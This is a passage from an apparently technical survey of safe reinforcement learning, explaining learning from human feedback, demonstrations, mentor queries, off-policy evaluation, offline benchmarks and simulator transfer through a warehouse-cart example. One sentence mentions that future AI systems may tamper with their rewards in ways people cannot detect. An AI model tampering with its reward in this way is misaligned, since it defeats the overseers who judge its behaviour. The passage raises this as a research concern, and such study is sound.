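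The researchers designed this task so that the competing agents would rarely encounter the trap during training. ReQueST also used λ = 0 here, which let it query any position on the map without finding a route there. In a car-racing game, by contrast, realistic trajectories worked best, and the researchers add that unrealistic ones can be hard for a person to interpret.

ReQueST collected labels without visiting unsafe states, but it trained its generative model on recorded trajectories of random actions, which can lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that one model can serve many later tasks, so any harm from recording the trajectories need not be repeated for each. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations or records of past failures.

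### Safe data from human players

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the safer option with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena by keyboard, with instructions to visit as much of it as possible but avoid danger. They could recognize the edge as dangerous without falling off it. The team trained a model on the contractors' 15,000 trajectories to predict future camera images.

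For the reward, contractors watched short clips generated by this model and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge. Labelling 700 clips took only 10 hours. The first 500 came from random actions, and the other 200 had especially high or low predicted rewards. The researchers also programmed a bonus for eating an apple, because an agent rewarded only for being close to one would stand beside it forever.

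The resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard model-free agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes, which Rahtz and colleagues say they made little effort to prevent. When they repeated the whole process without any trajectories that contained a fall, the final agent was about as safe. The contractors' curves had marked the area near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to avoid the edge without data from falls.

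A second version replaced the cliff with two blocks, and the distance between them determined the reward signal. Touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed them apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and barely performed the task. ReQueST was the only method that could collect apples, though in the smaller arenas it touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge in the first version.

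Simple labels worked much worse than curves. With only "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the networks had very few good examples to learn from.

### Judging a whole trip

Sometimes a person can say whether a trip was acceptable but can't give a rule for each moment. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) give the example of a car that leaves its lane. This may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed penalty for time spent outside the lane would be wrong in one of the two cases.

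Their method needs only a verdict on a whole trajectory, or on its first part. A neural network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is the predicted probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. If a cart trip has three steps with factors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10, the product is about 0.10, mostly because of the last step. The network learns the factors by comparing trajectories, so steps that are common in accepted trajectories get a factor near 1, even if they also occur in rejected ones. The method assumes that a violation can't be undone, so the product can only stay the same or fall as the trajectory continues.

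A constrained learning algorithm can then use these factors in place of a cost signal. Low and colleagues require the predicted probability of an acceptable trajectory to average at least 0.9. On 12 simulated tasks, the method learned policies that satisfied the constraint without access to the costs or the limit. The labels in the main experiments came from the simulator's hidden cost function, but the researchers also ran a small study with people.

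People judge trajectories that the agent has already carried out, including the unacceptable ones. This makes judging easier because they can see how each trajectory ended. But the learner finds out from these labels what counts as harm only after the harm has occurred.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People can also show a learner what to do. Suppose experienced drivers always go around aisle 3, although driving through it would be faster. If the learner knows that the drivers want to save time, it can infer that something makes the aisle unacceptable. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this inference. It trains a policy under its current guess at the constraints, then compares the policy's behavior with the experts' demonstrations. It rates places that the policy visits and the experts avoid as more likely to be forbidden, then trains again. If training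 takes place in the real warehouse, the cart may have to drive through aisle 3 before the algorithm learns to forbid it.

Many constraints fit the same demonstrations. The drivers may be avoiding just aisle 3, all narrow aisles, or all aisles with glass on the shelves. A ban on everything they didn't do would also fit. As *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* explains, researchers usually look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations likely. But a ban on aisle 3 alone would allow the cart into another aisle with glass.

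Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, look for policies that are safe under every constraint that fits. They describe each policy π by a list of expected features f(π), such as how often the cart uses each speed, and assume that every expected cost is a weighted sum of these features. The weights and limits are unknown. If policies π_1, …, π_k are safe, then so is any policy with

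f(π) = w_1 f(π_1) + … + w_k f(π_k)

where the w_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Its expected cost is the same weighted average of the demonstrated costs, and an average of numbers below a limit is also below the limit.

For example, suppose one driver always goes slow, a second goes medium on 40% of trips and slow on the rest, and a third goes fast on 10% and slow on the rest. Their crash rates are 0, 0.02 and 0.02, but the learner knows only that all three drivers are within the owner's limit. Mixtures of the three make up the entire feasible set, including the ideal 60/40 policy.

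Without the third driver, the mixtures would contain no fast trips. Fast trips might still be acceptable, but Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the mixtures can be guaranteed safe. For every policy outside the mixtures, some costs and limits fit all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. Demonstrations from a variety of drivers therefore help more than repeated demonstrations from one. The drivers can have different goals, which the learner doesn't need to know.

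Inferring a reward instead of a constraint can lead to unsafe behaviour. As with the earlier penalty of 20, any reward that makes the 60/40 policy optimal also makes "always medium" optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no reward function avoids this problem.

The guarantee requires accurate features. In 60 recorded trips, the second driver might easily go medium on 45% instead of 40%, and copying that share would give a crash rate of 0.0225. With a limited number of recorded trips, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the excess is probably small. The demonstrations determine which policies are allowed, but not which is best. To find the best one, the method runs an ordinary constrained learning algorithm, which may violate the inferred limits during training.

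*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations* avoids choosing a set of constraints. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to be among those the experts visited. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward. The algorithm also discourages predicting a higher value for these states than for the most similar demonstrated state, so the agent doesn't favor an unexplored shortcut merely because its predicted reward is high.

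For each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, people recorded 40 demonstrations without incurring any cost. The table compares the average cost and reward per episode for SafeQIL, SAC (which ignores cost), and the demonstrators.

| Task | SAC cost | SafeQIL cost | SafeQIL reward | Demonstrators' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals (point) | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries (point) | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
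| Press buttons (car) | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box (car) | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but never to the usual limit of 25. On the circle task, the earlier method VICRL had a cost of only 5 and nearly the same reward. SafeQIL also collects new trajectories throughout training, so it has to act in unfamiliar states. Its network can't distinguish a dangerous area from one that the experts had no reason to enter.

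### Asking for help

A demonstrator decides what to show, so the learner may later reach a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner sees an input x in each of T rounds and either acts on its own or asks a mentor what to do. If it asks, it takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ(x, a), which the learner never observes, is the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in that round, so the probability of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's.

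For the mentor's answers to be useful elsewhere, the researchers assume local generalisation. If π_m(x′) is the mentor's action for a different input x′, then

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

An answer for a similar situation is therefore nearly as safe as the right one. The learner doesn't need to know L.

Even with this assumption, a learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks a question falls towards zero. The proof divides the possible inputs into sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and two possible actions, and L is 1. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but hundreds of thousands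 of them reduce the learner's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to survive.

The researchers therefore also assume that the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough to learn in ordinary tasks without catastrophes. Their algorithm gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor, and it asks the mentor for help at random moments to keep the weights up to date. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not taken in a similar enough situation. The weighting limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

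Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero as T grows. This is stronger than most results in learning theory, where only the average regret per round has to approach zero. But the rates depend on n, the number of input variables. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so the values for a million rounds only indicate how quickly each quantity falls.

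| n | Regret | At T = 1,000,000 | Share of rounds with a question | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | 0.01 | T^(−1/6) | 0.10 |
| 2 | T^(−1/5) | 0.06 | T^(−1/10) | 0.25 |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | 0.52 | T^(−1/42) | 0.72 |

With ten variables, the share of questions would take 10^42 rounds to fall to a tenth. The theorem shows that a learner can eventually become self-sufficient, but a learner with a complex task might need a mentor for as long as it operates.

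In that model, the learner has to avoid catastrophe but doesn't have to earn reward. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could do both in a task where its actions permanently change its situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, under the usual assumptions of online learning and if the learner can transfer knowledge between similar states. The algorithm needs no resets and works even with infinitely many states. Both the total regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T.

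Regret in the 2024 model compares the learner with its mentor, so the guarantee provides little safety if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system.

### Recognising danger in time

A supervisor has to recognise danger early enough to prevent it. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error often happens hundreds of frames earlier. Slowing down a game also gives the supervisor more time to react than they would have in a warehouse. If the owner needed 0.8 seconds to react to a cart moving at 3 metres per second, the cart would travel 2.4 metres before braking and another 4.5 metres before stopping. The owner would therefore have to notice the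 danger while the cart was at least 6.9 metres away from it.

People can judge imagined trajectories without time pressure. In the apple experiment, contractors spent almost a minute on each clip, which showed less than a second of play. But the person has to recognise the danger in a predicted image, and some dangers give little warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, which looks fine until the grip opens. They suggest training the dynamics model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. An agent that stays close to safe behaviour might never need to learn about the drop, but that approach wouldn't have worked with the blocks, because they were in the way of the apples.

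People can sometimes predict a harmful outcome without having seen it. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists avoid certain substances even if nobody has been exposed to them. Demonstrators may not even have to identify the danger, because a habit of avoiding an aisle protects the cart even if they can't explain why they avoid it.

None of this helps with a danger that people don't recognise. Rahtz and colleagues' method assumes that people can recognise danger, which they consider reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong an assumption for future AI systems, which may find ways to tamper with their rewards that people can't detect. A warehouse can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If heavy loads gradually weaken a ramp without visible damage, a supervisor has no reason to block the next trip, experienced drivers will demonstrate the same route, and a mentor will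 recommend it. The owner could then learn of the danger only from an inspection, an engineer's calculation or the ramp's collapse.

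## Judging a policy from data already collected

If a ramp of the same design has already collapsed in another warehouse and the people there kept records, the owner can learn from that collapse without waiting for another. Off-policy evaluation applies the same idea to a whole driving policy, judging it from trajectories that a different policy produced. When it works, the owner can reject a dangerous policy before the cart follows it.

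### Reweighting recorded trips

Suppose the owner has logs from a cart that went slow on 90% of its trips and medium on 10%, and wants to know the crash rate of the 60/40 policy. The crash rate in the logs is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This is too low for the 60/40 policy, which would go medium more often. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each logged trip.

Let b be the policy that produced the logs and π the policy to be judged. Multiplying and dividing by P_b(τ) gives

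J_c(π) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) C(τ) = Σ_τ P_b(τ) × [P_π(τ)/P_b(τ)] × C(τ)

The last expression is an average over trajectories from b, so the owner can estimate it from the logs. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves the weight

w(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)

and the estimate

Ĵ_c = (1/N) Σ_i w(τ_i) C(τ_i)

The owner needs no model of the environment, but does need to know how likely b was to choose each action.

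For the cart, a slow trip has weight 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 and a medium trip has weight 0.4/0.1 = 4. The expected value of the estimate is

0.9 × 0.667 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.02

which is the true crash rate of the 60/40 policy.

Weighting raises the estimate's variance per trip to 0.0796, compared with 0.0196 for trips made with the 60/40 policy itself, so the same precision takes about four times as many trips. But the logged cart crashes only a quarter as often. Measuring the crash rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes either way, though the crashes in the logs have already happened.

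Long trajectories are much harder to reweight. The average squared weight for a single choice is 0.9 × 0.667² + 0.1 × 4² = 2. As a rough rule, dividing the number of logged trips by this figure gives the number of trips from the judged policy that would be as informative. If a trip involves ten independent choices of speed, the weights multiply and the average square is 2^10 = 1,024, so 10,000 logged trips are about as informative as ten trips from the judged policy. The 60/40 policy would choose medium at least four times on 62% of such trips, but only 1.3% of the logged trips contain that many medium choices.

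If each choice affected only its own stretch of the trip, the owner could weight the stretches separately and keep the figure at 2. The owner needs the product when an early choice changes the situations the cart meets later.

### What the logs have to cover

Importance sampling requires coverage, which for every state s that π can reach means

if π(a|s) > 0, then b(a|s) > 0

A policy that drives fast can't be judged from these logs, because they contain no fast trips. The formula still gives an estimate, though. For a policy that goes slow half the time and fast the other half, it gives each slow trip a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each medium trip a weight of 0. The estimated crash rate is then 0, while the true rate is 0.10. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, which is a warning sign that half of the policy's behaviour is missing from the data. More logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because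 they are equally likely in both worlds of the two-worlds proof, so v is 0.

The recorded state must also include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the risk. Suppose human drivers go fast only in empty aisles, but the logs don't record how crowded an aisle was. If fast driving crashes on 5% of trips in empty aisles and 35% in crowded ones, the logs will show a 5% crash rate for fast driving. A cart that ignored crowding would crash on 20% of its fast trips if half the aisles were crowded, and the logs would underestimate this even if they contained thousands of fast trips.

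### Predicting costs instead

Fitted value estimates avoid multiplying weights. The learner trains a cost network Q_c on the logged steps, using the target

c + E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ], with a′ from π

where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is an action the judged policy might take there. It repeats the training until the predictions settle, then averages them over the starting states. But if the logs contain no example of a′ in a similar state, the network has to guess, and the target passes that guess back to earlier states.

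A doubly robust estimate combines predictions with weights. For one-step trips it is

Ĵ_c = (1/N) Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a) Q_c(a) + w_i (c_i − Q_c(a_i)) ]

Suppose the network correctly predicts a crash probability of 0 for slow but wrongly predicts 0.03 for medium. For the 60/40 policy, the first term is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012. The second term averages 0.1 × 4 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.008, so the total is 0.02. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right, provided the logs cover the policy's actions. For fast driving, there are no recorded costs to correct the network's prediction, so the estimate is just that prediction.

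Good predictions can remove all the noise from the cart's reward estimate, since each speed always earns the same reward. Even perfect crash probabilities, though, would lower the variance of the crash estimate only from 0.0796 to 0.076, because most of the noise comes from which trips happen to crash.

### Refusing an unproven policy

An estimated crash rate below the limit isn't enough to justify using a policy if the true rate could easily be above the limit. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed calculating a confidence bound from the logs and using a new policy only if the bound meets the requirement. For a cost limit d, the owner calculates a value U that exceeds the true cost with probability at least 1 − δ, and accepts the policy only if U ≤ d.

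For example, a policy that goes slow on 80% of trips and medium on 20% has a crash rate of 0.01. Its weights are 0.889 and 2, so a trip's weighted cost is between 0 and 2. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this range, gives

U = Ĵ_c + 2 √( log(1/δ)/(2N) )

With δ = 0.05, reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 60,000 logged trips. The usual normal approximation would require only about 540, but about 7% of logs that short contain no crashes. With no crashes, both the estimate and its apparent standard error are zero, so even "always medium" would pass. The 60/40 policy could not pass reliably with any amount of data, because its true cost equals the limit.

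With ten choices per trip, a weight can exceed one million, which makes Hoeffding's bound too loose to be useful. Thomas and colleagues' method caps very large weighted rewards when calculating a lower bound on a policy's reward. The cap can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid. The owner can apply this method to crashes by calculating a lower bound on the probability of a crash-free trip.

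In a 2019 *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues turned the idea into a general design for what they call Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Such an algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and a separate part to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The test uses separate data because a search through many candidates tends to find some that scored well by chance. If 20 unsafe policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

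After a refusal, the owner can keep using the old policy. Safe policy improvement formalizes this by requiring that a new policy outperform a baseline with high probability, but it assumes that the baseline is safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield built from the logs and a list of safe and unsafe states. In the paper's experiments, the shield improved average and worst-case performance, particularly with little data.

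### Training a policy on logs alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy only on recorded data. According to Wachi and colleagues, this poses essentially no risk, since the learner never acts in the real environment during training. The risk comes when the new policy first runs. An ordinary learner would favour actions whose costs its network underestimates, and with no new crashes to learn from, it would not correct the error. Offline methods therefore try to keep the policy close to the recorded data.

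CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning) treats actions unlike those in the logs as unsafe. If the logs contained only slow and medium-speed trips, it would avoid fast driving even if fast driving were harmless.

*COptiDICE* (2022) reweights individual steps instead of whole trajectories. If d_D(s,a) is the share of logged steps in which the learner was in state s and took action a, and d(s,a) is the share under the new policy, the weight is w = d/d_D. The algorithm looks for weights that

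maximise E_D[ w × r ] subject to E_D[ w × c ] ≤ d_step

where E_D is an average over the logs and d_step is the cost limit expressed per step. Further constraints make the time spent in each state match how often the policy arrives there, so that some real policy could produce these shares. The algorithm also penalises large departures from the logs and uses a cautious estimate of cost.

Without those two precautions, the cart's problem has the conditions

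0.9 w_slow + 0.1 w_medium = 1 and 0.005 w_medium ≤ 0.02

Medium earns more, so the best choice is w_medium = 4 and w_slow = 0.667. The owner has found the ideal 60/40 policy without any new trips. But the method would return the same policy even if fast driving were harmless, because it cannot use these logs to give fast driving any weight.

### Results on the standard datasets

In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) present DSRL, a collection of over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, including robot navigation, running with a speed limit and driving. They produced the data by training online safe learners, such as CPO and PID Lagrangian, under various cost limits.

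The simplest safe method tested copies only the trajectories that met the cost limit. Its average cost was within the limit in all three groups of tasks, but it earned less reward than copying every trajectory. This selection works because the trajectories are long, so a low total cost usually reflects careful behaviour. On the cart's one-step trips, it would mostly select lucky trips. With 100 logged trips at each speed, about 80 of the 275 crash-free trips would be fast. Copying all 275 would give a crash rate of 0.075, compared with 0.083 for copying every logged trip.

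CPQ was inconsistent. Its average cost was 2.8 times the limit on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while on the driving tasks it had almost no cost and almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to errors in predicted cost. If the prediction is too low, the penalty disappears and the policy takes unsafe actions, whereas too high a prediction leads the policy to do very little.

In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on all 38 tasks with a stricter cost limit of 10 per episode. The table shows five of these methods. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest recorded totals for the task, and costs are scaled so that 1 is the limit.

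| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.46 | 6.72 |
| CPQ | 14 | 0.20 | 7.54 |
| CDT | 16 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| FISOR | 27 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| SDGD | 36 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

CDT uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict actions that fit a chosen reward and cost. FISOR uses the logs to identify states from which the policy can stay safe. SDGD, Chen and colleagues' own method, trains a diffusion model to generate trajectories within a given cost limit, then adjusts them towards higher reward.

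That adjustment can raise the cost, because the most rewarding trajectories in the logs are often unsafe. SDGD therefore lowers the reward label of any trajectory that incurs cost in its first few steps, which the robot carries out before planning again. The model can follow a new cost limit without retraining. However, SDGD makes only 2.1 decisions per second on a workstation graphics processor, while the race car used to test SOOPER needed 60.

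Meeting the limit on 36 tasks is a large improvement, but on six of them the average cost was above 90% of the limit, which leaves little room for sampling error. On both tasks where a car had to press buttons, SDGD stayed within the limit but earned slightly less than the lowest recorded reward.

These scores also come from running each finished policy in the simulator, for 60 episodes per task. With a real cart, this test would be the first exposure to danger. To avoid that, the owner would have to rely on a bound calculated from the logs.

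### Learning from recorded failures

Logs can also make later training safer without producing a finished policy. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a safety critic on recorded transitions that include failures. The critic predicts the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation:

Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q_risk(s′,a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the state violates the constraint, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. During online training, one policy proposes actions to earn reward. If the critic's estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy keep learning from new experience.

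The learner stores the proposed action together with the outcome of the recovery action, so the reward-seeking policy learns that dangerous proposals lead to low reward. Cai and colleagues' filter lacked this signal because it stored only executed actions. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling, their simulated robot rarely extracted a block without toppling others.

During online training, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to constraint violations was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's on six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. On the block task, removing the pre-training made the results much worse, but pre-training on 1,000 recorded transitions worked almost as well as on 20,000.

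The violations in the logs don't count towards this ratio. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that they had to violate the constraints to collect their data, and they did so deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various locations and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block task, they guided the gripper towards the target and added random movements when it was close enough to topple something.

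A critic trained on failures can also be too cautious. Recovery RL's critic estimates danger partly from what the untrained reward-seeking policy would do next. If that policy brakes badly, a cart moving at 3 metres per second, 9 metres from the wall, might well crash, although a competent driver could stop it in 4.5 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates danger from what the recovery policy would do.

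With the best possible recovery policy and no randomness in the environment, the risk is zero in every state from which the cart can still avoid a crash. If every other state leads to a crash within H steps, the risk in those states is at least γ^(H−1), so a suitable threshold separates the two groups exactly. A critic learned from limited logs isn't guaranteed to separate them. If every recorded action in a state is unsafe, the recovery policy may try an unrecorded one. Zhang and colleagues prefer an action that might be safe to one that is certainly dangerous, whereas offline methods usually avoid unfamiliar actions.

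### Who took the unsafe actions?

Pre-training on logs can reduce later violations to few or none, as Yu and colleagues note, but someone often had to cause the violations recorded in those logs. The conclusions the owner can draw depend on how those violations happened.

Collecting records of safe operation causes no harm. After 10,000 slow trips without a crash, the owner can be 95% confident that driving slowly leads to a crash on fewer than 0.03% of trips, but those trips alone don't show how risky fast driving is. With a sensor that records how far the load leans, the owner could learn more about fast driving, if they can assume that the lean changes smoothly with speed.

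Safe records can also show which actions are permitted. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from careful experts with others that earn more reward but may be unsafe. The policy imitates the higher-reward demonstrations, but takes only actions that the careful experts also took in the same state, with any frequency. This works when the constraint bans certain actions, but could fail when it limits an average. For example, if a careful driver goes at medium speed on 40% of trips, the policy could do so on every trip, with a crash rate of 0.05. The method also needs unlabelled trajectories to learn where actions lead, and in the experiments these included the possibly unsafe demonstrations.

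Accidents during ordinary operation are direct evidence of danger, and studying them causes no further harm, but the records must also include trips without accidents. Suppose a cart crashed on 28 of 566 medium-speed trips and 6 of 31 fast ones. Fast trips were more dangerous, with a crash rate of about 19% compared with 5% at medium speed, but accident reports alone would show only that more crashes happened at medium speed. Accident data also cover only the risks that operators were willing to take, in the conditions where they took them.

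Several offline methods depend on such failures. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2024) sorts recorded trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones and trains a policy to produce only the desirable ones. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from 50 trajectories with high costs and 200 unlabelled ones. Both used data from DSRL, so online learners had already taken the unsafe actions in a simulator.

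Deliberate trials give the clearest answers. The owner can choose speeds at random, which removes the bias that arises when drivers go fast only in empty aisles, and can record exactly how likely each choice was. If 100 warehouses with similar carts and floors shared the 31 trips needed to reject the fast speed, the 6 expected crashes would average 0.06 per warehouse. But the trials cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test, and the owner has to run them expecting some crashes.

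Too few trials can also leave a learner stuck. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, train robots on demonstrations that reach the goal and others that deliberately violate the constraint. On one simple navigation task, a robot given fewer than 125 demonstrations earned no reward. As it kept failing to reach the goal, its estimated safe set shrank until it predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it was. Discarding recent unsuccessful episodes reduced the number of demonstrations needed to 25.

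To avoid designing violations by hand, Quessy and colleagues also trained an agent for 4 million steps to produce varied behaviours, then selected 100 demonstrations that reached the goal and 100 that hit the obstacle. They could let the agent hit the obstacle freely because both the robot and the obstacle were simulated.

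## Trying unsafe actions in simulators, learned models and sandboxes

Quessy and colleagues could let their agent hit the obstacle because the task was simulated. The fifth premise of the argument, that every trial has real effects, is false in simulation. The cart's owner could simulate ten thousand fast trips and count the crashes without having to repair anything.

The owner can learn from those crashes only if the simulator resembles the warehouse. In the two-worlds proof, an engineer who couldn't tell which world the cart was in would build the same simulator in both, and its crash rate would be wrong in at least one. Simulated trips show the consequences of what the engineer already knows about brakes, loads and floors. That knowledge has to come from measurements, physics or earlier accidents.

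### How simulator errors become crashes

Suppose the simulator puts the crash probability at medium speed at 0.03, when it is really 0.05. With the limit at 0.02, the best policy in the simulator drives at medium speed on 0.02/0.03, or 67%, of trips. In the warehouse, its crash rate is 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.033, well above the limit. The policy passes every test in the simulator, even though training there has made it drive at medium speed too often by underestimating the danger. Overestimating the danger is safe but wasteful. If the simulator's figure were 0.08, the cart would drive at medium speed on 25% of trips and earn 1.25 instead of 1.4.

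Engineers often respond with domain randomization, which trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different friction, weights or motor strengths. The constraint usually applies to the average over all versions. Suppose medium speed has a crash probability of 0.01 on half the simulated floors and 0.09 on the other half, which are more slippery. The average is 0.05, so the 60/40 policy has an average crash rate of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and just meets the limit. If the real warehouse has a slippery floor, the crash rate there is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036, which exceeds the limit.

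As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a bound on the real cost of a policy trained this way:

J_c(real) ≤ J_c(simulated) + (γL/(1 − γ)) × W

The simulated cost is the average over the randomized versions. W measures how far the simulator's next state is from the real one, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states, and γ is the discount factor.

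With γ = 0.99, the last term is 99 × L × W. If moving the cart by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 1, then L = 1. If the simulator also misplaces the cart by one centimetre per step, the real cost could be up to 0.99 higher than the simulated one. That hardly matters if the limit is 25, but with a limit of 0.02 the error would have to be below 0.2 millimetres per step, even for a policy that never crashed in simulation.

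No finite L works if the cost jumps, as it does when the load tips over. The cost can also jump for the braking cart, because a centimetre can be the difference between stopping in time and hitting the wall.

W depends on the real dynamics, so nobody can calculate it from simulated data alone. SPiDR replaces W with a penalty based on disagreement between simulators. At each step, it simulates the same action in several versions of the simulator with different physical settings. It adds up the variances of the predicted next states, multiplies the sum by a constant and adds the result to the cost. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends on uncertain physics. According to a proof by As and colleagues, the policy meets the limit in reality if this penalty is at least as large as the error term it replaces. However, if every version leaves out the same slope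 in the floor, they can all agree on a wrong prediction.

The researchers tested policies trained only in simulation on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Policies from ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR's policies also earned more reward, because the others drove too fast and overshot the target. Another test moved policies from one simulator to a second that included effects the first left out, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit. So disagreement between versions of a simulator can be a useful warning even when none of them is right, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

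Domain randomization's failures on the real machines are as informative as SPiDR's success. The simulated results showed no sign of them, and the researchers found them by letting real robots exceed the limit.

### Fitting a model to real trips

If nobody can write down the physics, the learner can fit a dynamics model to recorded experience and try dangerous actions in that model. Methods that plan for every plausible model do this cautiously, starting from a safe policy, but many practical methods have no safe policy to start from.

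Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, study a robot that is given neither its dynamics nor the set of unsafe states. Four or five neural networks learn to predict the next state, and a separate classifier learns to recognise violations. Before every move, the planner uses the networks to simulate 500 sequences of eight actions. It rejects any sequence that leads to a violation under any network's predictions, and keeps the dozen remaining sequences with the highest reward. It then generates new sequences similar to those and repeats the process up to eight times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

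The table lists violations during the first 10,000 training steps on four Safety Gym tasks, averaged over three runs. The comparison method uses the same networks and classifier but subtracts a large penalty for predicted violations instead of rejecting the sequence.

| Task | Robust method | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, fewer obstacles | 16 | 184 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 231 | 746 |
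| Car, fewer obstacles | 7 | 104 |
| Car, more obstacles | 96 | 578 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the penalty method behaves near a hazard. Most imagined sequences there are unsafe, and the method still averages some of them into its next guess, which pulls the plan towards the hazard.

The robot had to encounter hazards to learn to recognize them. Training began with 5,000 steps of random actions, and the researchers call violations in the early stage inevitable. Even so, unsafe states were scarce in the data, and a classifier that labeled every state safe would have been right most of the time. The researchers therefore stored the unsafe examples separately and limited the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.

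The robust method reduces violations mostly by needing less data. On the point robot's harder task, 231 violations in 10,000 steps is a rate of 0.023 per step, barely below Safety Gym's usual limit of 0.025. But the robust method learned the easier point task in about 10,000 steps, including the random ones, while a Lagrangian method needed 4 million. (The paper calls this a 40-fold improvement, but its figures give 400.) At the Lagrangian method's target of 10 violations per 1,000 steps, 4 million steps would contain 40,000 violations.

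Liu and colleagues also made the task easier by giving the robot the relative positions of obstacles instead of the usual simulated laser readings. They consider it unrealistic to let a real robot collect the unsafe data and recommend training in a simulator first, which means someone still has to build the simulator.

### When imagined trips mislead

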